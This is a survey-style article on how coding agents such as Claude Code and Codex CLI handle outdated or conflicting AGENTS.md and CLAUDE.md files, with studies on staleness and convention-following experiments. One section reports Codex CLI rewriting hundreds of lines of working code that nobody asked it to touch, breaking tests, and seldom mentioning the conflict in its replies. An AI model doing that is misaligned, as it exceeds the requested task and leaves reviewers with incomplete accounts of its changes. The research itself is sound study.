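# Stale and contradictory instruction files and how coding agents resolve the conflicts

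## What instruction files are and how they reach the agent

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to read and edit a codebase and run commands, with limited supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two of the best known. The user describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, changes files, runs the tests and reports what it did. Each session starts from a blank conversation, so developers keep standing guidance with the code in an instruction file, a text file usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent receives before it starts work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Raychev and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 60,000 open-source repositories that include one.

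An instruction file can become outdated as the code changes, or it can contradict another instruction file or the user's latest request. How the agent handles this depends partly on the form in which each text reaches the model.

### Model, harness and context

On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce text. To open a file, it has to write a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, which software called the harness then carries out. The harness gives the model tools for running shell commands, searching the web, and reading, creating or changing files. It also assembles everything the model receives. Claude Code and Codex CLI are, strictly speaking, harnesses, and each can run with different models. When two agents behave differently, the cause may be the text the harness supplies or how the model's makers trained it to weigh that text.

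The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. It starts with the system prompt, which the maker of the harness writes to set general rules of conduct. User messages contain what the user types and some text that the harness adds. Tool output is the text that a tool call returns, such as a directory listing, test results, or the contents of a code file the agent opens. The context also includes the model's earlier replies and tool calls.

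OpenAI describes the Codex prompt as a "list of items". According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of that account, the first prompt in a turn contains a system message with general rules, a list of available tools, and an input that includes AGENTS.md and information about the local environment. The type of message that carries a piece of text matters because developers train models to follow system and user messages ahead of tool output, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy.

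### What the files hold and where they live

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put in CLAUDE.md what they would otherwise have to explain again: build commands, project layout, coding conventions and standing rules. Its sample lines are short and concrete, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" and "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`". The website for AGENTS.md, an open format, suggests including code style, testing instructions, security considerations and commit message guidelines, along with anything else one would tell a new teammate. Across the tasks for which Gloaguen and colleagues had developer-written files, the files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003.

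A developer can write the file by hand or have the agent draft it. The `/init` command in Claude Code makes the model analyse the codebase and write down the commands and conventions it finds.

Instruction files can sit in several places. A user-level file lives in the user's home folder (`~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` for Codex CLI) and applies to every project on that machine. A project-level file lives at the root of a repository, and the team shares it through version control, so one person's edit reaches everyone's agent. A nested file lives in a subfolder and covers that part of the code. Large projects can have many of these files; OpenAI's main repository has 88, according to the AGENTS.md website. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two more places, an organisation-wide file that administrators install on each machine and a `CLAUDE.local.md`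 for one person's private notes on a project.

The two harnesses differ in which files they load and when. At launch, Claude Code loads the files in the folder where the user started it and in every folder above that one. It loads a subfolder's file only once the agent reads, writes or edits something in that subfolder. Codex CLI loads its files once per run, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It reads the user-level file, then at most one file per folder from the project root down to the folder where the user started it. If a user starts an agent at the root of a repository and the agent then edits a payments service in a subfolder with its own instruction file, Claude Code will load that file and Codex CLI will not.

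Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md directly. By default, it does so only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or above it. So if a repository has both files, one team member's Claude Code and another's Codex CLI may follow different instructions.

### One session, step by step

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a Python project that once reported its progress with `print()`, the language's simplest way to put text on the screen. The team later moved to `logging`, a standard module that gives each message a severity level and can send it to a file or a monitoring system. Every module now uses `logging`, but CLAUDE.md still contains the line "Use print() for progress messages".

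In this example, the project tracks warehouse stock, and a user starts Claude Code at its root to add a low-stock warning.

The harness collects the user-level and project-level instruction files and puts them, in that order, into one user message directly after the system prompt. Above the files it inserts its own preamble, which Xu and Wu reproduce. The preamble directs the model to adhere to what follows and then adds, "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." The line about `print()` comes below that sentence.

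The task request arrives next, as another user message. It describes the warning the user wants and contains nothing about `print` or `logging`.

The model responds with a tool call, perhaps to list the project's files. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. When the agent opens `inventory.py`, the tool output includes this line of existing code: `logger.info("received %d of %s at %s", quantity, sku, location)`. The line has no preamble, and nothing marks it as the team's current practice. The context now contains two conflicting accounts of how the project reports messages, and the agent has to pick one when it writes the low-stock warning.

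The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads their output, and fixes what failed, repeating these steps until it writes a final reply. In Gloaguen and colleagues' own benchmark, GPT-5.2 needed about 12 of these interactions per task without instruction files, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed about 41. If the tests check only that the warning appears at the right stock level, they may well pass however the agent chose to report it.

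Codex CLI also delivers its files in a user message, but more plainly. It wraps the content in an `INSTRUCTIONS` tag under the heading "AGENTS.md instructions for" followed by the project path. It adds no sentence about overriding or exact obedience.

| Text | Form in Claude Code | Form in Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| General rules from the harness's maker | System prompt | System message |
| User-level and project-level instruction files | User message, below a preamble that demands exact compliance | User message, inside an INSTRUCTIONS tag |
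| Task request | User message, after the files | User message, after the files |
| Existing code | Tool output, once the agent opens the file | Tool output, once the agent opens the file |

Claude Code's harness does not force the model to follow CLAUDE.md, despite the strong wording of its preamble. Anthropic describes the file as context, not enforced configuration, and warns that strict compliance isn't guaranteed. Users who need an action to happen every time can write a hook, a shell command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides.

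The file does have the advantage of outlasting what the user types. When a conversation grows long, the `/compact` command replaces it with a shorter summary. Claude Code then rereads the project-level CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the context, but an instruction given only in conversation can disappear.

### What the files change when their content is correct

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files, which they call context files, help coding agents. They gave four agents 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark of GitHub issues, and 138 tasks from 12 less well-known repositories whose developers had written an instruction file. The agents attempted every task without a file and with one that an agent had generated through its recommended setup command. On the 138 tasks, they also worked with the developers' file, which the SWE-bench Lite repositories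 don't have. A task counted as solved if all the tests passed after the agent's changes.

Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the other tasks, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038). The effect on cost is much clearer, as generated files made runs 20% and 23% more expensive on the two sets of tasks, and developer-written files made them up to 19% more expensive.

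Some of that money went toward more careful work, since agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the repository. Some of it had little benefit. Most of the files included an overview of the codebase, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 Mini also used steps to find and read the instruction file, at times more than once, when its text was already in the context.

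The results clearly show that agents generally use the tools that the files name. Agents used `uv`, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. Use of repository-specific tools rose from fewer than 0.05 times per task to 2.5. So the flat success rate does not come from agents ignoring the files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which covers 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three repositories, attributes the failures to agents being unable to implement the change rather than lacking knowledge of the repository. The way agents received context in these runs made no measurable difference to correctness.

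The results from Gloaguen and colleagues may not generalize to other programming languages or newer models. All their tasks are in Python, which is so common in training data that a model may have already learned much of what an instruction file contains. Their models are also older than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which Xu and Wu ran later in 2026.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that Codex ran faster and produced less output with an instruction file, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that such files made agents more expensive to run. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had Codex redo 124 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) from 10 repositories, each time with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the median number of output tokens, the units of text that the model produces,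 fell by 16.58%. They did not evaluate whether the changes were correct, but they checked 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

The disagreement may come from the choice of tasks and measures. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only repositories with a single AGENTS.md that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They suspect the file spared the agent some searching by stating where things are, which is plausible for such small jobs. Gloaguen and colleagues measured steps and dollars, while Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, and found that median input tokens rose by about 3% with the file. Whether an instruction file saves effort overall is still unsettled.

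Both studies compared having a file with having none, and neither compared a correct line with an outdated one. But an agent that uses `uv` because the file names it may use `print()` for the same reason, even if that line is out of date. In the warehouse project, the CLAUDE.md line calling for `print()` can conflict with the code (the modules use `logging`), with another instruction file (a user-level or nested file calls for `logging`), or with a request (the user has just asked for the new warning to go through `logging`).

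## What makes an instruction stale, and how common it is

An instruction is stale if it was correct when someone wrote it and a later change to the project made it wrong. In the warehouse project, the `print()` line went stale when the project moved to `logging`. The project here includes the team's tools and decisions as well as its code. An instruction to run a style checker goes stale when the team stops wanting that check, even if the checker still works.

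Four other kinds of line are easy to confuse with a stale one. The table uses hypothetical lines from the warehouse project's CLAUDE.md.

| Kind of line | Example | State of the project | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | "Use print() for progress messages" | Every module used `print()`, and the team has since moved to `logging` | The file |
| Wrong from the start | "Run the tests with `make test`" | The project has never had a `make test` command | The file |
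| Sound rule that the code violates | "Store prices as whole cents" | One contributor stored prices as decimal fractions | The code |
| Migration target | "Use logging for progress messages" | The team has converted half of the modules so far | The rest of the code |
| Merely useless | "Indent with four spaces" | A formatter already indents every file that way | Nothing, although deleting the line would shorten the file |

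In the first four cases, the file doesn't match the code, and an agent can't tell which case it is from the current text of the two. A developer can distinguish a stale line from one that was never right by checking whether the modules used `print()` at the commit (a saved set of changes) that added the `print()` line. Version history is less helpful for recognising a violated rule or a migration target, because that depends on what the team wants. A project in which half the modules use `logging` looks the same whether the team is still converting the rest or gave up a year ago.

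Agents can mistake a stale instruction for a sound rule that the code violates. Xu and Wu quote a reply in which Claude Code listed practices in four existing modules "which go against CLAUDE.md", although the experiment had set up the file as the outdated source.

Some instruction files repeat style rules that a linter or formatter, a program that checks or fixes code style automatically, already enforces. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa et al., 2026) calls this fault Lint Leakage and confirmed it in 58 of 100 files from popular open-source projects, more than any other fault it catalogued. The AGENTS.md of Google's adk-python, for example, specified two-space indentation and a maximum line length of 80 characters. A redundant rule does no harm to the code while it is accurate, but it can go stale. If the team raises the line limit in the formatter's settings,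 the copy in the instruction file stays at 80 until someone updates it.

### Rules, descriptions and references

Each line in an instruction file is a rule, a description or a reference. A rule states what to do, such as "Run the tests before you commit". A description gives information about the project, such as where the API handlers live. A reference points to a command, a path or a document.

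*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) estimated how common each kind of statement is. The census covers 22,854 GitHub repositories with recent activity and at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Of these, 6,006 had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the root. Claude Haiku 5.5 split the files into 341,852 statements, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the statements from a sample of 992 repositories. In an average repository, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references. These percentages depend on a model's judgments. Zarzycki also classified 60 statements by hand before looking at the models' labels, and the hand and model labels agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases.

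Descriptions go stale when the code they describe changes. Supabase, which makes an open-source database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. For the next 13 days, according to Xu and Wu, a skill file (a guide to a particular kind of work) still described the dashboard as using React 18 and instructed agents to avoid React 19 patterns. The instruction depended on the description, so the upgrade made both wrong.

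References break when someone renames, moves or deletes their target. For 24 days after the Codex team deleted a document, the AGENTS.md in its repository still contained an instruction to update it. The project is large and active, and OpenAI makes both Codex and the agent that reads the file. The maintainers eventually corrected the text.

A rule can't be true or false, so it goes stale only when the team no longer wants it. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) describes a commit that deleted an instruction from the AGENTS.md file of rsyslog, a program that collects log messages. The commit message was "AI support: Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh". Comparing the file with the code might not have revealed that the instruction was stale, since a team can stop using a script and still keep it in the repository.

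"Use print() for progress messages" is hard to place in this scheme. It is phrased as a rule, but Xu and Wu argue that it records how the code looked when someone wrote the instruction. If so, it is a description that became false when the code changed. They contrast two easier lines. An agent should follow "Run the tests before you commit", and it can check "We use print for progress messages" against the code. The `print()` instruction could be either a rule or a description. The team may have chosen `print()` because another program reads the screen output, in which case the move to `logging` was the mistake.

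The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a similar ambiguity in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical. But if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake and should change what is in the basket, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective's list is wrong. So where the mistake is depends on what the list is for, which a reader can't tell from the words on it. Similarly, "Use print()" reads like an instruction, but it may have been written as a record of what the code already did.

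The setup commands that generate instruction files tend to turn existing coding practices into instructions. An agent that runs `/init` infers those practices from the code, and OpenAI's prompt for the Codex version, as dos Santos and colleagues summarise it, also asks for a concise, instructional document. A model that finds `print()` in every module may well write "Use print()".

A stated reason would often resolve the doubt. One project sampled by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues has the line "Avoid hard-coded waits to prevent timing issues in CI environments" (CI servers automatically build and test each change). A maintainer can check whether timing on those servers is still a problem. But Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives, meaning statements with any binding force, give no reason. The census probably also undercounts the lines that a code change can make false, because a classifier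 that goes by wording will count "Use print()" as a rule.

Some rules avoid this problem. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues also quote the line "Follow the existing code style and conventions", which stays correct when the code moves from `print()` to `logging`, because the agent has to read the code to follow it.

### Checking files against the code

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) measures how often references go stale. Treude and Baltes used DOCER, a checker that researchers had built for README files and wikis, and left its detection rules unchanged. Their random sample of 356 public repositories contained 612 instruction files.

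DOCER uses text patterns to find everything in the current instruction file that looks like a code element, such as a function, constant, script or file path. It searches for each name in today's source code and in the source code as it stood when the team first committed the instruction file. If the name was in the earlier code but is missing today, DOCER flags the reference as stale. If the name is in today's code, DOCER treats the reference as valid. It discards names found in neither version as noise.

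The patterns matched 29,454 candidate references, of which 18,048 existed in the code when the instruction file was new. Of those, 230 (1.27%) no longer existed, but they were spread over 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample). At least half of the affected repositories had one flagged reference, and the most in any repository was 20. In the mistral.rs project, AGENTS.md referred to a conversion script that no longer exists. In dagu, a CLAUDE.md referred to a function that the developers had apparently renamed when they rewrote the user interface.

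A single flag is fairly weak evidence. One of the two researchers checked 50 flagged references by hand and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The false alarms came from patterns loose enough to match ordinary English words that had once appeared somewhere in the source. Multiplying 23.0% by the 64% of flags judged genuine gives roughly 15% of repositories, but this correction is crude because one repository can have several flags.

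It is harder to estimate how many stale references DOCER misses. Suppose a team writes a function a year after creating CLAUDE.md, mentions it in the file, and later deletes the function from the code. Its name is missing from the code at both moments DOCER examines, so DOCER discards the reference. The same step discards references that were wrong from the start. These don't meet the definition of stale, but the team remains unaware of them.

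DOCER also checks only names. It could flag the warehouse project's `print()` line only if the word `print` had disappeared from the source, so one leftover call in an old script would make the reference count as valid. A stale line about storing prices as decimal fractions may contain no name to search for. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise measure of how common the problem is.

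### Files that nobody revises

A less direct way to estimate staleness is to count the files that nobody has changed since their creation. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, finding that developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration artifacts after first committing them. Xu and Wu cite this as a finding about 441 company repositories, but only 217 of them contained any AI configuration that passed the original study's checks. The artifacts also include tool settings, agent definitions and saved commands, which may need fewer changes than a CLAUDE.md. The histories run from January 2025 to February 2026, so artifacts created in the last few months had little time to go out of date.

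Other researchers found lower shares. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 6,145 configuration files, most of them for Claude. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files for three agents, from repositories that coding agents contribute to.

| Study | Sample | Never changed after the first commit |
|---|---|---|
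| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Configuration artifacts of all kinds in private company repositories | 73.8% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | Agent configuration files | 58.5% |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files in mature open-source projects | 50% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot | 33% to 41%, depending on the agent |
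| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 files from highly starred projects | 24% |
| Zarzycki | Root instruction files of popular, active repositories, taken together for each repository | 18.2% |

Popularity probably explains part of the spread, since the two lowest figures come from projects with many stars. Age also matters, because a file with a single commit may just be recent. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, 66.5% of the files were less than six months old, and Mohsenimofidi and colleagues collected theirs in 2025, when AGENTS.md was still new.

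Dos Santos and colleagues treat an instruction file as faulty if it has only one commit. They call this fault Init Fossilization, meaning that a developer generates the file with a command such as `/init` and nobody reviews or updates it afterwards. They took the idea from 5 of the 14 practitioner articles they reviewed, and found the fault in 24 of their 100 files. To check that these projects weren't dormant, they counted later commits to the rest of the code. All 24 projects had some, and two had more than 1,500. Stale lines are therefore likely, but a single commit doesn't show that `/init` generated the file or that any line in it is wrong.

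The census casts doubt on the link with `/init`. Zarzycki found text typical of such a command in 15.8% of repositories with instruction files. Developers had edited 82.4% of these after creation, compared with 81.7% of the others. Neither percentage accounts for the age of the files, but in popular repositories, generated files don't seem to be neglected more than others.

Outdated instructions can remain in a file after it is edited, because most edits add text. In the Claude Code files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected, the median commit added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three agents. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read 169 commits to the ten AGENTS.md files with the longest histories. Developers added instructions to existing sections in 78 of these commits, modified instructions in 59 and removed them in 23.

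*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. Over a file's lifetime, the number of instructions more than tripled. Wholesale rewrites, defined as commits that removed at least three quarters of a file, accounted for 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared. These rewrites shortened files only temporarily. In 52 files examined before and after their first rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

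Developers were also less likely to delete an instruction the older it was. If they were clearing out lines that had gone stale, the opposite should happen, since an old line has had more time to become wrong. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a line is there and don't dare to remove it. In the model, the chance h(a) that someone deletes a line of age a, measured in commits, is

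h(a) ≈ ρ(a) · s(a), with ρ(a) = e^(−ba)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for the line, and s(a) is the chance that the line is surplus. At the fitted value of b, 0.222, the chance of recovering the reason halves about every 3.1 commits. The chances of deletion shrink so quickly that maintainers would never individually delete 74.5% of the instructions, even over an unlimited number of commits.

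Another possible reading is that bad lines are deleted early and the old lines that remain are sound. Chakrabarti tested a model in which some lines are more likely to be deleted than others, and it fit the data worse than a constant rate of deletion. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if knowing the reason for an instruction makes it easier to delete. The evidence is still correlational, and it doesn't show how many of the old lines are wrong.

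### Documentation debt

Software engineers call postponed maintenance technical debt. When a team takes a shortcut to save time, the work it puts off is the principal of the debt. The shortcut slows other tasks until the team does that work, and this recurring delay is the interest. Documentation debt is the part of technical debt that comes from outdated documents.

In the warehouse project, the fix looks small, since someone only has to find and correct one line in CLAUDE.md. But the harness loads the file every session, so, as Xu and Wu point out, the same mistake can recur in every task, for every team member, until someone corrects the file. Until then, reviewers have to spot each new `print()` call and have it changed. An outdated README causes problems only when somebody reads it.

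The work needed to fix a stale line can also grow. If reviewers miss some of the new calls, the team will have to convert those too. And once nobody remembers where the line came from, it takes more work to decide whether removing it is safe. Chakrabarti puts an upper limit on that work. A maintainer who doesn't know the reason for a line can try running the agent without it, but testing one line at a time isn't enough, because two lines may prevent the same mistake and the harm appears only when both are removed. To rule this out, the maintainer would have to test every combination of lines, and a file with n lines has 2^n of them. For the median file in the study, with 39 instructions, that is about 550 billion combinations. If the reason is recorded, the amount of work no longer depends on the length of the file.

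This calculation overstates the difficulty for plain descriptions. A maintainer can check whether a dashboard still uses React 18 by looking at the project's list of dependencies. The calculation applies better to rules without a stated reason, and to lines such as "Use print()" that may or may not be rules.

A stale line creates extra work for the team only if agents act on it. Treude and Baltes note that a file can be stale without affecting what the agent produces, and they call for controlled experiments that compare agents' output with and without outdated lines.

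## When the file and the code follow different conventions

In 2026, two groups of researchers gave coding agents a written rule together with working code that broke it, had the agents add something new, and checked whether the new code matched the rule or the existing code. The rules concerned conventions, such as whether to use `print()` or `logging`. An agent that picks the outdated convention usually gets no error message, because the program still runs.

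### A written standard against working code

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies agents that lack a fact their edit depends on, but in one of its experiments the agent has two sources for the same fact and they disagree. The agent works in a folder that contains STYLE.md, a document with ten engineering rules, and existing modules that demonstrate a practice for each rule. It has to write handlers, functions that each process one kind of request.

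Every handler involves a decision on all ten points. Some concern naming and layout, such as how to capitalise handler names. Others affect whether the program works properly, as in these three cases.

| Point | Better form | Worse form | Risk of the worse form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts of money | Whole cents | Floating-point fractions | Rounding errors |
| Fields in a request | `.get()` with a default value | Direct indexing | A crash when the field is missing |
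| Timestamps | With a time zone | Without a time zone | Times that are hours off |

The researchers varied how many of the ten rules the code contradicted, and report results for four and for ten. With four conflicts, the other six rules agreed with the code, so the agent always had ten rules to satisfy.

In earlier designs, an agent could read every fact at the start and write all its answers with a single shell command. To make agents decide each point separately, Mohammadi and colleagues had a script release the tasks one at a time, each only after the agent had written the previous handler. They encoded the task text so that the agent couldn't read ahead, and they gave each task different arithmetic so that no single template would fit. A program then checked whether each handler followed the document, the existing code, neither, or a mixture.

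In all 39 trials, the agents followed STYLE.md on every contested point. The trials covered three model tiers in one harness and a second, independently built harness. The result held whether the code contradicted four rules or ten, and whether a task came early or late in the series. No agent edited STYLE.md or the old modules to remove the contradiction. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of full compliance is 91% to 100%, so 39 trials are too few to rule out an occasional exception.

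### Swapping good and bad practice

If STYLE.md asks for good practice and the old modules are sloppy, an agent may store money in whole cents only because it has learned that this is sensible, so its code would match STYLE.md even though the agent hadn't followed it.

To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues reversed the two sources in some of the trials, so that STYLE.md prescribed the worse form and the existing code used the better one. The agents still followed the document. They divided money into floating-point fractions, indexed request fields directly, used a clock without a time zone, and inserted values directly into log message text.

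The agents must have taken the worse practices from the document. If they had relied on good habits or imitated the existing modules, they would have used whole cents and included time zones.

In the inverted arm, the agents may have followed the document rather than the code because it carried more authority, because it was written in prose, or because they read it at a different point from the code. Mohammadi and colleagues say their trials can't separate these explanations.

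STYLE.md also reaches the agent differently from CLAUDE.md. It is an ordinary document in the workspace, and the task instructions included rereading it. The result therefore concerns a standard the agent was told to reread, which may influence it more than a document it happens to find.

### A wrong standard compared with none

Teams also need to know how much worse a wrong standard is than no standard. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same ten points to compare a standard that matched the code, no standard, and a standard that required the worse form while the code used the better one. They ran ten trials of twelve tasks in each condition and counted how often agents wrote the better form.

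| What the agent had | Scored decisions | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| A correct standard and code that agreed with it | 1,125 | 100% |
| Only the code | 1,065 | 33% |
| A stale standard and code that contradicted it | 1,195 | 0% |

The maximum is 1,200 decisions per condition, but the researchers scored a decision only if the handler contained exactly one of the two forms. Trials did not vary in the top and bottom rows, where every scored decision used the better form when the standard was correct and none did when it was stale.

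Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a stale standard is worse than no standard, because it suppresses what the agent would otherwise infer from the code. The figures support the claim, at least for these ten points, but the explanation is less certain. With only the code, agents still wrote the worse form in two decisions out of three, so they inferred less from it than one might expect. The other 33% may even be points on which the agents' own habits happened to match the code. A condition with neither a standard nor example code would have settled this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

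Existing code had far more influence in a larger study. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add an endpoint (an address at which the service answers requests) to a small web service that manages tasks and projects. They tested six pairs of opposing conventions, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text, using two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI. When the service had no endpoints to copy, the agents made the same default choice for each pair in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints used the opposite convention, the agents followed the code instead, again in 359 of 360 runs.

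The prompt may explain part of the gap between 33% and nearly 100%, because Zhu and colleagues asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. The location of the existing code may matter too. When the three existing endpoints for tasks used one convention and the three for projects used the other, an agent adding a task endpoint nearly always copied the task endpoints, and used the project convention in only 4% of runs. The agents in the STYLE.md experiment may have given the old modules little weight if they saw them as examples from another part of the program.

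### Forty projects with an outdated file

Xu and Wu tested real instruction files, which the harness loads at launch. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, the agent had to choose between two conventions four or five times. The existing code consistently used one, and the instruction file specified the other. The feature request described only what the program should do.

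There were 16 kinds of choice, including how to report progress, store money and signal errors. Each kind appeared in 11 or 12 projects, and in about half of them Xu and Wu swapped the convention in the file with the one in the code. In some projects the file specified `print()` and the code used `logging`, and in others the reverse. A model that always used `logging` would therefore match the file about half the time and the code the rest of the time. The swap serves the same purpose as the inverted arm in the STYLE.md experiment.

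Xu and Wu ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each run started from a fresh copy of the project, and the harness approved file edits automatically. No user was present to answer questions. In half of the runs, the user-level instruction file contained an extra sentence about precedence. When a repository's documentation and code disagreed, the agent was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out each inconsistency in its final reply. Each of the two agents ran every project twice in each condition, for a total of 320 runs.

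A script classified each choice as matching the file, the code or neither. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' final replies, without knowing which condition they came from, and recorded whether each reply mentioned a conflict. Xu and Wu then restored the project's original tests, in case an agent had changed them, and ran them with hidden tests for the new feature.

Without the precedence sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%. With the precedence sentence, 91.4% of all choices matched the code.

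| Result | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply names a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

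In the 79 runs where Claude Code mentioned the conflict unprompted, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file, so it clearly hadn't overlooked the code. A user who reads about the conflict in the final reply can correct the file or ask for a change, but only after the agent has written the code. Codex CLI almost never mentioned the conflict unless told to in the precedence sentence, so its users would rarely have found out.

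The tests didn't detect outdated conventions either, as long as the agent left the existing code alone. Claude Code passed every test in all 80 runs without the sentence, even though most of the conventions it used were outdated.

### One project under both conditions

In the warehouse project, suppose first that the user-level file is empty when the user asks Claude Code for the low-stock warning. The agent sees the calls to `logger.info` in `inventory.py` but still adds a line such as `print(f"low stock: {sku}, {quantity} left")`. Its final reply mentions that the existing modules use `logging` although CLAUDE.md asks for `print()`. The feature works and the tests pass, but if the team sends its log messages to a monitoring system, the new warning won't reach it.

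If the user-level file contains the precedence sentence, but CLAUDE.md still has the outdated line and `inventory.py` hasn't changed, Claude Code instead writes something like `logger.warning("low stock: %s, %d left", sku, quantity)`. Its reply again lists the conflict, which the team can use to correct CLAUDE.md.

The code in this example is illustrative, but Xu and Wu show the same pattern in one of their Claude Code runs on a project where the file also asks for `print()` and the code uses `logging`. Across all projects, the sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code by 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). Runs with the sentence took slightly less time and used slightly fewer tool calls.

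The stale file had the same wording and the same place in the context in both conditions, so the difference must come from the added sentence. That sentence combined a rule about precedence with a request to report every inconsistency, and Xu and Wu didn't test the two separately, so it isn't clear which was responsible. The request may make an agent compare the file with the code more carefully. For Claude Code, the rule probably accounts for most of the difference, since the agent was already reporting conflicts without being asked. Codex CLI rarely did so, and the request may have mattered more for that agent.

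### When the agent rewrites working code

In 20 of its 80 runs without the precedence sentence, Codex CLI wrote its new code in the outdated style and also rewrote existing modules to match AGENTS.md. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if the agent removed at least 20 lines from pre-existing Python files. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine files.

One of these projects, kanbanlite, had an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column` in `model.py`. AGENTS.md asked for string constants instead. Codex CLI replaced the enumeration, and the project's original tests could no longer import `Column`.

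The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewrites, and these were the only test failures in the experiment. An agent can consistently update every module and test in a small project, but code outside the project may still depend on the old names. The original tests represent that outside code. In the three rewrites that passed, the agent had still made a large change that nobody asked for.

The rewrites were concentrated in 12 of the 40 projects. Codex CLI worked on each project twice without the sentence, and it rewrote the code both times in eight of the 12 and once in the other four, for a total of 20 rewrites in 24 runs. This consistency suggests that something about the project prompted the rewrite, perhaps the wording of its file or the kinds of convention involved. Xu and Wu don't identify what it was.

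The final replies were little help here too. Only two of Codex CLI's 80 replies without the sentence mentioned a conflict between the file and the code, and both came from rewrites. In the other 18 rewrites, a reviewer would see hundreds of changed lines, but the reply never explained that AGENTS.md and the existing modules conflicted.

With the precedence sentence, Codex CLI didn't rewrite existing code in any run. Claude Code didn't do so in either condition, even though it followed the file nearly as often. An agent can therefore follow an outdated rule in new code without imposing it on old code. Each harness ran with only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference comes from the models or the harnesses.

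### Money and configuration

Both agents mostly followed the stale file for 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where less than half of what Claude Code wrote matched the file. Without the sentence, Claude Code made 22 or 24 choices of each kind, so these two kinds must account for at least 24 of the 49 choices in which it departed from the file.

For money, one possible reason is that the new feature has to exchange values with existing code. If a function in the warehouse project expects 1999 to mean $19.99, passing it 19.99 will give wrong results. A new message written with `print()` doesn't affect the surrounding modules this way. An agent that traces how amounts move through the program may therefore see that following the file would cause a bug. Something similar could apply to configuration if new code has to read its settings from where the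 rest of the program keeps them.

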